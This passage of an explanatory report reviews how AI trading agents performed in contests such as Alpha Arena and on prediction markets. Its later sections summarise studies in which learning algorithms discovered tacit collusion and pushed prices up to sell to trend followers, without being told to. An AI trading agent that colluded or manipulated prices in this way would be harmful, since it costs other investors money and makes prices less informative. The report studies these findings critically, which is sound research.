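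In June 2026, the group tested whether a better model would help. It replayed 416 situations from its records to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7, and measured how far the result of each choice fell short of the best available in hindsight. The average shortfall was between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points for all three models, a difference well within chance. The test included only two families of models and used the same software for each, so a stronger model might still do better with more time, data or tools.

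The models did differ in price. The 416 decisions cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus. At those rates, an agent deciding every 15 minutes would cost about $17,000 a year with Fable and $700 with Qwen. On a $10,000 account, even an agent using Qwen would need to earn 7 per cent a year to cover the model's cost.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, also used real money. The start-up Nof1, which is building tools for people who want to run trading agents, held the first round from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies without human help. They saw prices and technical indicators but no news. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

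| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the models lost about 30 per cent of the $60,000. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62 per cent.

By 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, according to *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025). Ross simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and found that it did as well as the best model about 10 per cent of the time. If six traders bet at random and independently, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one of them does that well.

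High leverage explains much of the large swings in returns. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* shows Claude's account on 20 October, when it was up 23 per cent. The account was worth about $12,300 but held positions worth $91,000, so a fall of about 13 per cent in those coins would have wiped it out. Two weeks later, the account had lost more than half of its 20 October value.

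Nof1 had encouraged this to some extent. In early tests, the models traded so often that fees dominated their results, so the company rewrote the prompt to favour fewer, larger trades and allowed leverage. This reduced fees but made each mistake more expensive. The models were also sensitive to small details. Several misread a list of prices ordered newest first, even though the prompt explained the order. Nof1 says the contest was too short to show which model trades best.

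A second round moved to US technology shares. Struct, a website that tracks prediction markets, dates it to 19 November 2025. Eight models each competed in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per contest. They lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20, which had the best result, made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

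### Trials that beat the market, or seemed to

Trials with shares and no leverage have gone better. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models manage simulated portfolios of 15 large US companies for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. All made money. GPT-4.1 earned the most, 6.3 per cent, and the median return was about 3.6 per cent. The results table has no comparison with buying and holding, but the S&P 500 rose about 5 per cent over the same weeks, and only four models gained more than that. The models' returns exclude trading costs.

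The same models did far worse on Polymarket, a prediction market, where 17 of the 21 lost money. GPT-4.1 lost 34 per cent there. (*Prediction Arena* (2026) tested six models on such markets with $10,000 of real money each.)

Yu and colleagues argue that the models' decisions were better than guesses, because carrying them out several days late made the results worse. The evidence comes mainly from Polymarket. For shares, a two-day delay slightly improved the average return.

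Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, make the stronger claim that language-model agents can consistently beat buying and holding. Their Agent Market Arena combined four agent designs with five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each of the 20 combinations made simulated trades in two stocks and two cryptocurrencies once a day during August and September 2025.

| Asset | Buy and hold | Best agent | Agents that did better than holding |
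|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | +46.9% | +40.8% | 0 of 20 |
| BioMarin | −6.9% | +23.7% | 16 of 20 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | +5.0% | 2 of 20 |
| Ether | +18.6% | +39.7% | 5 of 20 |

The agents did better than simply holding the asset in 23 of 80 cases, and 16 of those 23 involved the one asset that fell in price. An agent that is sometimes out of the market, or bets against it, tends to do better than holding when the price falls and worse when it rises. The calculation again ignores trading costs.

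One design, modelled on a hedge fund, accounts for 10 of the 23 successes. It produced exactly the same return with all five models on each asset, including a loss of 29.15 per cent on Tesla. That fits Qian and colleagues' finding that an agent's design matters more than its model, but the match could also come from a software fault.

### How long a trial has to be

The rule of thumb for telling skill from luck comes from a short calculation. Suppose a trader has a record of T years and an annual Sharpe ratio of S. The average return has a standard error equal to the annual volatility divided by √T, so it lies S√T standard errors above zero. The usual test asks for at least 1.96, so the record has to last:

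T = (1.96 / S)²

For a Sharpe ratio of 1, that is 3.84 years, or nearly 1,000 trading days. Even then, a trader whose true ratio is 1 has only a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, because her measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. She needs almost eight years for an 80 per cent chance.

The same formula gives the Sharpe ratio that an agent would have needed in each trial:

| Trial | Length | Sharpe ratio needed |
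|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first round | 17 days | 9.1 |
| DX vaults | 21 days | 8.2 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months | 4.8 |
| LiveTradeBench | 50 trading days | 4.4 |
| Wang's 2026 back-test | 217 trading days | 2.1 |

The best of the 21 stock traders in LiveTradeBench had a ratio of 2.64, far below the required 4.4. Even that result was probably partly luck, because it was the highest of many scores.

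In Agent Market Arena, the best agent trading Tesla had a ratio of 6.47, which passes the test easily, but simply holding Tesla also passes, at 6.00. Passing shows only that Tesla's price rose a great deal. To show skill, an agent would have to beat holding by a clear margin, and this one earned less than holding, with slightly smaller swings.

Running thousands of agents does not solve the problem, because all 3,505 DX vaults traded the same 12 coins during the same 21 days. Repeating the test in different markets, as Wang did, helps more, although three periods are still few. Repeating a run within the same period also shows how much of a result is noise. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

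Short trials can still reveal a trader with a very large edge. The best Swedish high-frequency firms would have stood out in every trial in the table. Nothing in these results suggests that a general-purpose model with public data and fairly simple software has an edge that large, though the trials cannot rule out a small one.

### Newer systems and funds

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent result. Its paper-trading account gained 34.5 per cent between 11 March and 28 August 2026, compared with 14.4 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, though it also fell further from its peak. The system combines language-model analysts with a program that buys shares whose prices have been rising. But the account ran on fixed-rule fallbacks, so the gain cannot be credited to the language models. Wang's simple trend rule also beat the market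 in 2026, which suggests that following trends worked well that year with or without AI.

In replays with the language models switched on, Jia and colleagues' system still beat the market. When they held a constant amount of cash instead of letting the models decide how much to hold, the estimated return hardly changed.

Few trials have used the strongest recent models. Wang used small and mid-size models, and the 2025 contests used models that are now at least a year old. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran a simulated contest in US shares from November 2025, found that models could explain finance well but struggled to trade profitably. Newer models may have similar weaknesses, but models have improved so quickly at other tasks that old results are a poor guide.

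Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金* (2026) describes Bracket22, a small fund where Brian Kelly trades his own money with four AI agents. One tests strategies, one studies price charts, one challenges the others' arguments and one coordinates the work. Kelly says the agents cost $30,000 to $40,000 a year, while his previous fund, with seven or eight employees, cost about $5 million. He still makes the final decisions, and he has published no returns, so outsiders can't tell whether he trades any better with the agents.

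Another firm, Intelligent Alpha, has a fund driven by language models and publishes a test of how well they forecast company earnings. ThinkAdvisor reports that in the last quarter of 2025, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68 per cent of the time. Such forecasts may be useful where share prices do not already reflect them.

Large financial firms use language models for research but usually keep a person in charge of trades. Some small investors are less cautious. According to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* (2026), Americans are handing their share portfolios to AI agents and using AI to write their own trading programs.

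### What trading firms keep private

These trials are weak evidence of how specialised systems perform inside trading firms. A contest agent typically gets public prices, some headlines and a prompt, while a trading firm can give its systems private data, fast connections, years of its own trading records and tested methods for controlling risk. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that the contest agents should perform better inside a top hedge fund. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, also says that models need sophisticated software and data to have a chance, though his company sells that kind of software.

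Moran's count of 11 trading contests fits this view. At least one model made money in each contest, but the median model made money in only two. These results give a fair picture of how general agents perform when trading on public data, because contests publish losses as well as gains.

Firms have good reason not to publish their trading methods or results. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in the magis blog post *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that many practical trading techniques never appear in print, so AI agents cannot learn them from public text. He also thinks newcomers might succeed where established firms are slow to change their methods. Those who did would probably stop talking about it, because a profitable strategy is worth more than the publicity. Public results could therefore stay poor for some time after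 a few private agents start making money.

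## Whether better forecasting makes money in prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. One contract might pay $1 if tomorrow's temperature in New York passes 30°C and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents then implies a 60 per cent chance.

Prediction markets are the clearest test of whether an AI agent can profit from forecasting well. An agent that correctly predicts a company's earnings can still lose money on the shares, because their price also depends on what other investors expected. A prediction market contract, by contrast, pays out based on what actually happens, often within days. AI systems now forecast events about as well as the best people, yet most that have traded publicly in these markets have lost money.

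### Level with the best people, behind the price

Each season, the forecasting website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which people and bots answer about fifty questions on topics such as elections and wars. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave bots a 15 per cent chance of winning the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, bots took the top two places, the first time an AI system had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

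The bots' lead had built up over the summer. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was already first and bots held five of the top ten places. Luck still matters a lot over fifty questions. Preseen's bot, for example, was third in spring but 40th partway through the summer.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, a difference easily explained by chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so the typical bot is well behind the best ones.

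The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it, arguing that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the price changes, even when it shouldn't. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but its objection matters for trading because a trader who only copies the market price earns nothing.

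*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used ForecastBench's public data to compare 527 entries with the market price on the day each forecast was due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for multiple tests. The comparison is slightly harsh, because the price that forecasters saw was ten days old and many entries come from older models. But three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the ten-day-old price. ForecastBench's own baseline models were given that price and scored 68.1 on its index, while copying it would have scored 70.9.

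### One contract

Suppose the temperature contract has a bid of 58 cents and an ask of 60, and an agent correctly puts the chance at 64 per cent. According to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), Kalshi, one of the two largest prediction markets, charges a fee of 7 per cent of the price times one minus the price, with the price in dollars. At 60 cents, the fee is 0.07 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 1.68 cents.

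| | Cents per contract |
|---|---|
| Value at the agent's probability | 64.00 |
| Midpoint between bid and ask | 59.00 |
| Edge before costs | 5.00 |
| Half the spread | −1.00 |
| Fee | −1.68 |
| Expected profit | 2.32 |

Costs use up more than half of the edge. If the true chance were 61 per cent and the agent knew it, its forecast would still be better than the market's, but it would lose 0.68 cents on average by buying.

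The agent can avoid crossing the spread by bidding 59 cents and waiting for a seller. The fee for a waiting order is a quarter as high, and the lower price and fee together raise the expected profit to 4.58 cents if the order fills. But the agent then faces the same adverse selection as a market maker, because the seller may have seen a newer weather forecast or, in a contract about a company or a government, may be an insider.

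The contract costs 61.68 cents including the fee, so 2.32 cents is a return of 3.8 per cent. That is excellent if the contract settles tomorrow, but if it settles in a year and the exchange pays no interest, a safe bond might earn as much. Traders therefore have a reason not to correct small errors in the prices of distant events.

Research costs money too. Astral Codex Ten's author paid $8 for one forecast from the company FutureSearch, whose system worked for five minutes and cited 212 sources. At a profit of 2.32 cents per contract, an agent would need to buy 345 contracts, for about $213, to recover the $8. A thinly traded market may not have that many for sale at 60 cents.

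Skill takes a long time to show, even in a market that settles on facts. Each contract either gains about 38 cents or loses about 62, so the standard deviation is 48 cents, twenty times the expected profit. The agent would need around 1,600 independent bets of this kind before its average profit was two standard errors above zero.

### When a better forecaster gains

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how accuracy turns into profit. Let p be the agent's forecast, q the market price and t the true chance. Suppose the agent buys contracts in proportion to p − q, and sells if that number is negative. Each contract is worth t − q more than it costs, so, for a yes-or-no question and leaving out a constant for the scale of the bets, the expected profit before costs is:

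(p − q)(t − q) = ½[(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + ½(p − q)²

The term in square brackets is the accuracy edge, the market's squared error minus the agent's. The last term measures how far the agent disagrees with the price, and it is never negative. Subtracting the cost of moving the price gives the actual profit. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money on average as long as the disagreement term covers that cost.

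The formula also shows how an inaccurate forecaster can make money. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60 per cent and the agent's estimate is 90 per cent. The agent's error is three times the market's, but the true chance is still above the price, so every contract the agent buys gains 10 cents on average. If it buys one contract for each percentage point by which its estimate exceeds the price, it buys 40 and has an expected profit of $4, with the accuracy term contributing −$4 and the disagreement term $8.

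The size of the bet still matters. An agent that believed its own estimate of 90 per cent and followed the Kelly criterion would bet 80 per cent of its money, four times the right amount.

With three or more outcomes, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can still lose by choosing the wrong bet. Suppose three candidates trade at 10, 89 and 1 cents. The agent's forecast is 61, 39 and 0 per cent, and the true chances are 5, 10 and 85 per cent. The forecast is badly wrong, but closer to the true chances than the market prices are. If the agent bets only on its largest disagreement with the market, the first candidate, it pays 10 cents for a contract worth 5 cents on average. If it bets on all three in proportion to its disagreements, it buys 51 contracts on the first candidate, sells 50 on the second and sells 1 on the third. On average, it loses $2.55 on the first and $0.84 on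 the third but makes $39.50 on the second.

Gu and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial variations, this way of betting is the only one that guarantees an expected profit whenever the forecast has a lower squared error than the price and trading costs are low enough. Other measures of accuracy each have their own version of this strategy. The guarantee covers only whether the agent makes money on average, not how much it makes or how large its losses may be along the way.

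They then tested the rule on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. The simulation used the bid and ask prices of the time and assumed that orders did not move them. Most models lost money, but the best ones did well:

| Model | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return on money bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +11.7% | +27.2% | +38.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3% | +16.7% | +29.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9% | +15.9% | +26.7% |
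| GPT-5.5 | −15.4% | +32.2% | +16.8% |

The first three were slightly but significantly more accurate than the price, while none of the entries in Dominus's analysis was clearly more accurate. Newer models or the choice of questions may explain the difference. The table shows one version of the betting rule and some of the best results, so a new test would probably give lower returns.

In a small live trial, an agent running Gemini 3 also made money, turning $200 into $360.67 after $26.31 in fees over 26 days of trading on Kalshi in April and May 2026. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain shrinks from 80 to 24 per cent. Its annualised Sharpe ratio was 3.35, but it would need to be about 7.3 over 26 days to make luck an unlikely explanation. Gu and colleagues give a 90 per cent confidence interval of 0.9 to 6.1, but the usual formula gives a much wider one that includes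 zero. One of the researchers works for Kalshi, which earns fees when people trade. The trial does show that an agent can carry out the strategy at real prices, at least with $200.

### Six models with $10,000 each

The largest live test of general-purpose models in these markets had worse results. *Prediction Arena* gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. From 9 February they also traded with real money on Polymarket, the other large exchange.

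| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.0% | 0 |

The average loss on Polymarket was 1.1 per cent. The two columns of returns cover different periods, but the paper reports an average Kalshi loss of 22.6 per cent over the same four weeks as the Polymarket figure. That is hard to reconcile with its other figures, which show the average Kalshi account down 13.8 per cent on 14 February and 24.0 per cent on 9 March, a fall of about 12 per cent between those dates. Even 12 per cent is far more than the models lost on Polymarket.

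The models could search all of Polymarket and ignore any contract they had no view on, but on Kalshi they could trade only a fixed list of 29 series of contracts. Between 71 and 97 per cent of each model's settled positions on Kalshi were bets on the weather. Anyone on the other side with a professional weather model would have had better information than an agent with a web search tool.

They also traded much less there, making about 17 trades a day in total, compared with 51 on Kalshi. One of the six made no trades, which brought the average loss down. An agent with no edge loses less when it trades less, so smaller losses don't show better forecasts. In Arora and Malpani's back-test, a small, old language model lost $111 and a program that traded at random lost $5, but the model traded 25 times as many contracts. The model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random program about 6.

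Trading costs could explain much of the Kalshi loss. Spreads were often 2 to 5 cents. If a contract trades around 50 cents with a 4-cent spread, an agent pays 2 cents to cross half the spread and about 1.75 cents in fees. It pays both again if it sells before the contract settles, so a round trip costs 15 per cent of the stake. An agent with no forecasting skill that made two such round trips with its whole account would lose more than a quarter of its money on average. The models closed between 51 and 83 per cent of their positions early. Polymarket was probably cheaper, since it charged no trading fees in 2025.

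Models that did more research did not get better results. Claude Opus 4.5, which used the most computation, lost more than Grok 4.20, which used the least. The accuracy of a model's first bet on each contract was a better predictor of its final result. Six models are too few to establish either pattern, but Metaculus saw something similar in its spring 2026 tournament, where eleven bots used the same model with different search tools and got nearly the same scores.

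Good forecasts didn't protect Grok 4.20's account from several bets losing at once. The model was right for 17 days in a row, and its account was up 15.5 per cent on 6 February. Five days later, several related positions settled against it, and the account lost 9 per cent in under six hours.

*Prediction Arena* also ran four newer models with simulated money for three days in March. Their Polymarket returns ranged from −10.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 to +6.0 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three days are far too few to say whether either result reflects skill.

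### From $35 to $2 million

Specialised systems may do much better than general models with a standard prompt. The founder of Preseen told Astral Codex Ten's author that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which would require an average gain of about 5 per cent a day.

The story depends on the founder's word, and founders whose bots lost everything have little reason to talk about it. But it is at least plausible, because Preseen's system has done well in open contests, and an agent that can check hundreds of small markets a week will find errors that no person has time to look for.

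The founder said he could not multiply the money by as much again, because Kalshi had offered only a limited amount of easy money, his AI had already taken it, and rivals with similar systems were now competing for what was left. His account fits the theory of capacity well, though $2 million is far more than an agent needs to pay for its own server. Position limits would slow further growth in some contracts even without rivals.

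### Profits that need no forecast

The prices of linked contracts are sometimes inconsistent. If exactly one of three candidates must win and "yes" contracts on them cost 40, 35 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and collect $1 whoever wins. If the three prices add up to $1.05, she can buy "no" on every candidate for $1.95. Two of the three must lose, so she collects $2. Either way she makes 5 cents before fees. Her remaining risk is that a price changes before she has bought the whole set.

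Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) estimate in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that traders made $39.6 million on Polymarket in this way between April 2024 and April 2025. The top ten accounts made $8.2 million of it, about a fifth. The top account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, a pace that suggests it was a bot.

Traders made little from links between separately listed questions on the 2024 US election, such as who would win and by how much, though finding such links might seem the most useful job for a language model. Saguillo and colleagues used one to compare about 46,000 pairs of markets on the election, and it marked 1,576 as linked. An automatic check reduced these to 374, and the researchers confirmed only 13 by hand. Traders had made about $95,000 from those 13 pairs, a tiny part of their total profit from linked markets. Nearly all the rest came from links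 that the exchange itself had set up, which a simple program can check by adding up prices.

In a later study, *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) estimate a far smaller total of $1.12 million over more than two years. Their estimate for the period that Saguillo and colleagues studied is $291,424, less than 1 per cent of the earlier figure.

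The two studies count different trades. Saguillo and colleagues group everything an account bought within about an hour, and they include sets that leave out unlikely outcomes. A trader who bought the first candidate at 10:00 and the last at 10:50 might have made money, but she was also betting on how prices would move in between. Gebele and colleagues count only complete sets bought within ten minutes, or contracts that a trader acquired and exchanged within about ten seconds. They also exclude gaps between "yes" and "no" on the same question, which make up $10.6 million of the earlier total, because Polymarket matches both from one order book. In a week of records containing 308 million messages, they found only 20 mismatches between the two sides, all apparently data errors. The smaller figure may miss some slower traders, but it is the better guide to what a bot could have collected with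 little risk.

Almost all of the $1.12 million came from a feature that lets traders take profits without waiting for settlement. In a race between candidates A, B and C, Polymarket will exchange a "no" on A and a "no" on B for $1 in cash and a "yes" on C. What the trader gives up is worth the same as what they receive, because at least one of the "no" contracts must pay $1, and both do if C wins. If the two "no" contracts cost $1.15 together and a "yes" on C sells for 20 cents, a trader can buy, exchange and sell within seconds and make 5 cents.

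Polymarket offers no exchange in the opposite direction, so a trader who finds an error on that side usually has to buy a complete set and hold it. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 pricing errors on that side and only 36 on the other. Traders quickly correct errors that pay immediately but often leave those that would lock up their money.

Ten addresses made about three quarters of the profit from these exchanges. The typical profit per exchange also fell from about $1 in early 2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests growing competition.

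These sums are tiny compared with those in other markets. Even the larger estimate, $39.6 million, is a thousandth of Jane Street's trading revenue in 2025. It is also less than 1 per cent of the amount at stake each year in races to trade on outdated quotes on the world's stock exchanges, excluding futures. The smaller estimate comes to roughly half a million dollars a year.

Forecasting can earn more than arbitrage, but the profit also has to come from other traders in the same contracts. Polymarket's trading volume during the 2024 US elections was about $3.7 billion. An agent that traded 1 per cent of that and earned 3.8 per cent, as in the temperature example, would have made about $1.4 million if its own orders had not moved the prices.

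## When learning algorithms profit from market power

Besides getting better information and reacting faster, traders can raise their profits by using market power, the ability to influence prices for their own benefit. Traders who know the same thing can earn more by competing less with one another, and a trader who can move a price can sometimes profit from the movement. In simulations, learning algorithms have found both methods without being told to look for them. It is much less clear that they would do so on a real exchange.

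### What two traders gain by holding back

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $20.50 when everyone else expects $20. As in the earlier example of Kyle's model, every 1,000 shares of net buying raise the price by 2.5 cents, but this time the price impact stays the same however the two traders behave. Their average profits depend on how much each buys:

| | A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
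|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 6,667 | 6,667 | $1,111 | $1,111 |
| Both hold back | 5,000 | 5,000 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| A cheats | 7,500 | 5,000 | $1,406 | $938 |

By holding back, the two traders keep the price lower and each earn 12.5 per cent more. Either can make an extra $156 by cheating. But if A cheats and B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A loses $139 in each, which is more in total than it gained. A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to share the profit that a single trader would make. In tacit collusion, traders achieve a similar result without an agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against cheating.

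This is harder in a financial market than among shops that post their prices, because B cannot see A's order, only the price, which noise traders also move.

### Two programs that learned to trade less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether simple learning programs would collude in such a market. In each round, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and its true value comes out at the end. Two informed speculators know that value in advance, while noise traders buy and sell at random. Other investors, such as pension funds buying protection or small investors following chart patterns, ignore the news and buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price to limit both its pricing errors and the inventory it holds.

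The researchers replaced the two speculators with Q-learning programs that knew nothing about the market's structure or about each other. Each program saw the last round's price and true value, as well as the new asset's value, and chose one of 15 order sizes. Its table of estimated payoffs had 46,500 entries, one value Q(s, x) for each order x in each situation s. After every round, it updated one of them:

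new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, x′)]

Here π is the profit from the round, and max Q(s′, x′) is the highest estimate for any order x′ in the next situation, s′. The weight on new information, α, was 0.01. The discount factor, ρ, was 0.95, so a dollar in the next round counted as 95 cents now.

Suppose the estimate for buying 5,000 shares is $24,000, the order earns $1,250, and the best estimate for the next situation is $25,000. The term in square brackets is then $1,250 + 0.95 × $25,000, or $25,000. The estimate for buying 5,000 shares moves 1 per cent of the way towards that figure, to $24,010. The estimates are large because they include profits from all future rounds.

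The programs started with random orders and gradually made fewer random choices. After a million encounters with a particular asset value, a program still chose at random 61 per cent of the time, but after ten million it did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulations, each of which ran until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

To measure the outcome, Dou and colleagues compared the programs' profit, π, with the profit from full competition, πᴺ, and from a perfect cartel, πᴹ:

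Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

In the example with two traders, $1,111 each gives a score of 0 and $1,250 each gives a score of 1.

### Threats when noise is low, mistakes when it is high

The programs earned more than competitive profits at every level of noise. When noise traders' orders were tiny compared with the programs' orders, the average score was about 0.75, which meant about 10 per cent more profit than under competition. With more noise the score fell, then rose again when noise was very high. Goldstein has since summarised this as collusion at low and high noise but not in between, though in the paper's results the score stayed above the competitive level even where it dipped.

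At low noise, the programs had learned to retaliate. The researchers showed this by adding a surprise order, after learning was complete, that pushed the price against the programs. A surprise order 0.25 per cent the size of a program's usual order had no effect. After one of 2.5 per cent or more, both programs traded much more aggressively in the next round and slightly more aggressively in the round after that, then held back again. The response was about as strong at 2.5 per cent as at 15 per cent. When the researchers hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

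During the early random phase, large orders earned more than small ones, so both programs learned to place them. Once both were consistently placing large orders, profits shrank, and so did the programs' estimates of what large orders would earn. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders paid well after a round in which the price had moved only moderately. Small orders kept the price moves moderate, which led to more small orders. After a large price move, placing large orders was still the better choice, and that response works as a punishment even though no program reasoned about threats.

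When noise is high, the price reveals little about what the other program did, so retaliation can't work. The programs traded less because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose noise traders buy 20,000 shares in the example. A speculator who bought 7,500 loses about $2,300, while one who bought 5,000 loses $1,250. After a few such losses, the program's estimate of what the large order earns may be so low that it almost never tries that order again, and the error remains. If noise traders sell instead, the large order looks better than it is, but the program keeps using it and soon corrects the estimate. The programs therefore tend to stop placing large orders, even though these would earn more on average.

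Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". When noise was high, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It made more money, and its rival did not react.

Other investors suffer in both cases. In the example, competing traders close 33 cents of the 50-cent gap between the price and the share's true value, while colluding traders close only 25. Across the simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity, meaning the market absorbed noise traders' orders less easily. Collusion by retaliation also partly undermines itself, because it makes prices less informative and depends on informative prices to work.

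Algorithms on the other side of the trade may behave similarly. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to quote spreads wider than the competitive level.

### Pushing a price up and selling to followers

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a follow-up with algorithms that also plan by predicting how their current orders will change the market they face later. The simulated market includes investors who buy after prices rise and sell after prices fall, as well as arbitrageurs who have a limited ability to bet against mispriced assets.

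Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $20 to $20.50. Two planning programs buy heavily together and push the price to $21, and trend followers start buying too. The programs then sell to them while the price drops back towards $20.50. If each program buys 10,000 shares at an average of $20.40 and sells them at an average of $20.80, it makes $4,000. The programs can do the reverse with bad news.

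This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far above the true value, each program does best by selling before the other. And if one stops cooperating so early that no bubble forms, the other can't punish it much, because there is little profit to withhold. The planning algorithms still learned to coordinate when trend following was strong enough, using a more elaborate version of the price triggers. Goldstein shows that neither competitive traders nor the basic Q-learning programs produced the same pattern.

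The damage also differs from that in the first experiment, where the programs traded too little and prices responded too weakly to news. Here they trade too much, prices overshoot, and the market becomes more volatile and more prone to sudden reversals.

### From the simulation to a real exchange

Goldstein argues that experiments with algorithms are more credible than experiments with people, because people may act differently in a laboratory, whereas an algorithm cannot detect that it is in one. This is convincing for a Q-learning program, which has only its table of estimates, but a language model might recognise a test. The argument also doesn't address other reasons why a laboratory result may fail elsewhere. For example, the same algorithm can learn something different in a different market.

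The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during US trading hours, that would take between three and a half and 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Much reinforcement learning is done this way.

Newer algorithms also learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a more modern method could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about two trading days at one round per second. This weakens the objection about training time. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the algorithms punished a one-round price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable. But the simulated market had only two firms and perfectly predictable demand, which makes cheating much easier to detect than in a noisy stock market.

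The narrow range of allowed orders is a more serious problem for the profit figures. Dou and colleagues let the programs choose only from orders between slightly below the cartel's and slightly above the competitive one, or about 4,830 to 6,830 shares in the example. Two programs choosing at random from that range would score about 0.68, not far below the learning programs' 0.75. The programs' reactions to surprises, and the loss of their extra profit when they could not see past prices, are therefore stronger evidence of collusion. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) similarly warns that high profits do not prove collusion, because they can have other causes.

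The programs also faced the same rival, using the same kind of algorithm, for millions of rounds. On a real exchange, firms enter and leave, change their software and trade many assets at once. Training in a simulator does not solve this, because a program learns to deal with simulated rivals and the real ones may be quite different.

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a small language model in a pricing game against a rival that copied its last price. The model learned to keep its price high because the rival would match any cut, but it never learned to punish a rival's cuts. When two copies of the model played each other, both charged high prices, even though either could have undercut the other without provoking a response.

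### Fewer threats in a replication

Tran and Yu also repeated the trading experiment with Q-learning programs, using a wider range of orders. To test for retaliation, they made two copies of a running market, forced one trader to cheat in one copy, and compared how its rival behaved in each.

With moderate noise, the results confirmed the learning flaw. The programs cut their orders by 86 per cent of the difference between the competitive and cartel levels, but when one cheated, it gained 23 per cent of a round's competitive profit and its rival never reacted. Programs that maximised only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by future punishment, traded even less. Even a program with no rival traded too little. The effect disappeared when the programs also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed.

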